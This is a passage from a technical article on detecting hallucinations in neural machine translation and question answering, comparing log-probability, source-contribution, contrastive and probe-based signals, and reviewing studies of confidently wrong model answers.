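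The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on the same kinds of alteration that appear in the test. The comparison also somewhat inflates the performance of log-probability, because NLLB 1.3B both supplied the log-probabilities and generated the high-temperature sentences, with sampling settings that made low-probability words more likely. A detector without access to the Sinhala source reached an AUROC of 0.850, so many of the alterations were recognisable from odd English alone.

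The full detector does use the source, though. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke paired each translation with the wrong Sinhala source sentence, its AUROC fell to 0.540. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations with the right source and all of them with the wrong one.

The next test used eight systems' real translations of 1,485 Sinhala sentences. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke measured the rank correlation between log-probability and the share of words the detector flagged. If low confidence and detector flags coincided, the correlation would be strongly negative. The table also shows how many flagged translations were among the system's least confident 30%.

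| System | Flagged by the detector | Of those, in the least confident 30% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 600M | 51 | 28 (55%) | −0.103 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 70 | 41 (59%) | −0.132 |
| mBART-50, many-to-one | 93 | 53 (57%) | −0.176 |
| M2M-100 1.2B | 129 | 76 (59%) | −0.215 |
| mBART-50, many-to-many | 140 | 87 (62%) | −0.248 |
| M2M-100 418M | 253 | 152 (60%) | −0.303 |
| mT5 | 329 | 222 (67%) | −0.437 |
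| OPUS-MT | 433 | 237 (55%) | −0.369 |

More than half of NLLB 600M's flagged translations were among its least confident 30%, about the same share as for OPUS-MT, which had over eight times as many flagged translations. These counts don't support Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's conclusion that strong systems are confident in most of their remaining errors.

The correlations differ so much partly because flags are rare in the stronger systems. If a share f of translations is flagged and the rest all tie at zero, even a perfect match between flags and low confidence gives a correlation of only about

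$$-\sqrt{3f(1-f)}$$

This limit is −0.32 for NLLB 600M and −0.72 for mT5. Dividing each correlation by its limit gives 0.33 and 0.61, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.80 for predicting the detector's flags from log-probability. Confidence agrees less with the detector for NLLB 600M than for mT5, but the gap is much smaller than the original correlations of −0.10 and −0.44 suggest. Some of the agreement may come from sentence length. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so longer translations score lower, and longer translations also have more words that the detector might flag.

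The real translations had no human labels, so it isn't known how many of the flags were correct. The detector's false alarm rate on synthetic data was 4.5%. At that rate, 1,485 sound translations would produce about 67 flags, more than NLLB 600M's total of 51, so many of that model's flags could be false alarms. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that the detector flags some harmless paraphrases, such as "stated" for "said", and legitimate inserted subjects.

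For NLLB 600M, 22 translations had a detector flag but neither low confidence nor low LaBSE similarity. These are the best candidates for confident hallucinations, and a bilingual reader could check them in less than an hour.

### Correct translations with low confidence

The *HalOmi* dataset has human labels, and its examples include both hallucinations that score well and correct translations that score poorly. The table gives the scores for some English–Spanish translations. In every column, a higher score should mean a better translation.

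| English source | Spanish translation | Human label | Log-probability | Source contribution | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | Unchanged | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | Correct | −1.99 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Full translation | Correct | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | "Amigo" hallucinated | −2.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
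| ":Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" | Fully hallucinated | −2.18 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| A sentence mentioning advertising's "big guys" | Contains a made-up word for "big guys" | Partly hallucinated | −0.72 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| A sentence about the former Speaker Newt Gingrich | Adds "de Representantes" after "Cámara" | Partly hallucinated | −0.39 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The model's confidence was lower for "Kemet." than for any of the hallucinations. A threshold low enough to leave it unflagged would also leave unflagged the Spanish question "Why don't you do it?", which the model gave as the translation of "Oh".

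A single unlikely token lowers the average log-probability of a short output more than that of a long one. A token with a log-probability of −8 lowers the average by 2.7 in a three-token output, but by less than 0.3 in a 30-token output. A rare name can therefore largely determine the score of a title or an interjection but have little effect on the score of a long sentence. For the same reason, the made-up word for "big guys" barely affected the score.

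"Jeez" is difficult for a different reason. It has many acceptable translations, so the model spreads its probability over them. The external check, LaBSE similarity, gives the same false alarm. Its score is also low, perhaps because no single Spanish phrase has exactly the same meaning.

Some disputed cases depend on the label as much as on the detector. A Spanish reader might well regard "Cámara de Representantes" as a normal translation of "the House" in a sentence about American politics. If additions that anyone could infer from the source don't count as hallucinations, the model's high confidence was justified.

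### Predicting the same word without the source

A confident word is less suspicious if the source is what made the model confident. One way to check is to have the model predict the same word again with an empty source, and compare the two log-probabilities:

$$d_i = \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \ln p(y_i \mid \varnothing, y_{<i})$$

Dale and colleagues call this contrastive log-probability. It has the same form as the mutual information that van der Poel and colleagues used to correct summaries, except that both terms come from the same model.

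In the example of the sleeping cat, suppose "bed" has a probability of 0.98 with the photograph and 0.95 without it. The difference in natural log probability is 0.03, so the photograph contributed almost nothing. If "sofa" has a probability of 1/3 with the photograph and 0.05 without it, the difference is 1.9. Ranking by entropy makes the false word, "bed", look safer than "sofa", and ranking by this difference reverses the order.

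Dale and colleagues tested this on the *HalOmi* translations in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words. They compared ordinary log-probability, contrastive log-probability and two ALTI+ scores: the total contribution of the source to a word, and the largest contribution from any single source token. If a word consisted of several tokens, they used the worst score among them.

For languages with a lot of training data, contrastive log-probability detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability did. Source contribution also detected them better than ordinary log-probability, although log-probability was better at ranking whole sentences. A logistic regression combining the scores did noticeably better than any single score, which suggests that the scores carry partly different information. Log-probability mainly flags the beginnings of words and sentences, whereas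 source contribution tends to be low at the ends of words. Using both may therefore catch more of a hallucinated phrase, including the later tokens that entropy misses.

Comparing a model's probabilities with and without the source also produces false alarms for words that are predictable from the preceding text. The word "the" after "on" may have a probability of 0.97 with or without the photograph, and "York" after "New" is predictable whether or not the city is in the source. A practical check should ignore function words and add up the differences over a whole name or phrase. The comparison is less reliable if the model was not trained on examples with empty sources, because its predictions without a source may be erratic.

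A more serious limitation is that the contrast measures whether the output depends on the source, not whether it agrees with it. The Currie Cup table's mention of Western Province makes that name more likely in a sentence about the winner, so the difference may be large and positive even when the model wrongly names Western Province as the winner. Contrastive log-probability and source contribution are therefore suited to detecting content from outside the source, but can miss intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from it. Detecting those requires checking the sentence's meaning, for example with an entailment model or a rule that compares the sentence with the table cells.

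The contrast takes one extra prediction per token, much less computation than sampling ten new outputs, but it can't be used with services that return only text.

### Certain answers without a source

All these checks use the source as a second piece of evidence. If a model answers a question from memory, there is no document or image to remove. Removing the question wouldn't help much, because the question can make both right and wrong answers more likely. For example, asking for the national animal of Greenland raises the probability of the correct answer, "polar bear", but also of "Arctic fox", which a model might give instead. The checker has to find outside evidence or rely on signals from the model itself.

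Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied how often confidence fails in this setting. They wanted to exclude cases in which the model had simply learned the wrong answer, so they looked for errors that passed three checks:

1. The model knows the answer. It has to give the correct answer six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling.
2. It answers wrongly when the same question follows a different introduction, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project.
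3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations had certainty above the threshold.

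One of the introductions contained deliberate spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing, so the result might have depended on strange prompts. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 prompts that were more natural, including instructions to be factual and concise. The range was almost the same, at 9% to 43%. The table shows the share of hallucinations above the threshold for Mistral 7B, before and after instruction tuning.

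| Certainty measure | Questions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With a set of ten natural prompts, the base model gave wrong answers to 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 9.2% of the Natural Questions it knew. Multiplying these error rates by the shares for first-token probability suggests that the model made confident errors on about 0.9% and 3.6% of the known questions, respectively. The experiment leaves out questions the model doesn't know, so it can't provide a total rate of confident errors.

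Both studies conclude that instruction tuning weakens the link between uncertainty and error. About 20% of the base model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. But the table sets a separate threshold for each model, and the tuned model did better on Natural Questions with first-token probability. Much of the harm from tuning may therefore come from keeping a threshold set before tuning. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion, so greater size did not remove the problem in that comparison.

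The confident errors also recurred more often than expected by chance. In the first study, the base Mistral model's confident errors on Natural Questions under two different introductions overlapped by 34.5% (questions in both sets divided by questions in either). Random sets of its errors of the same size overlapped by 12.5%. Checking whether the answer changes when the prompt is rephrased will therefore miss some confident errors.

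In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer if it seems likely to be wrong. Methods based on certainty did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on the confident ones, partly because the test selects those errors by their high certainty. A linear probe on the model's hidden states lost little accuracy on the same cases. Training the probe on more of the confident errors improved it, and it then beat the other methods by 1 to 5 percentage points. The hidden states can therefore contain signs of an error that the output probabilities don't show, but a probe needs labelled errors from the model it checks. A probe trained on a generic set of questions was less effective.
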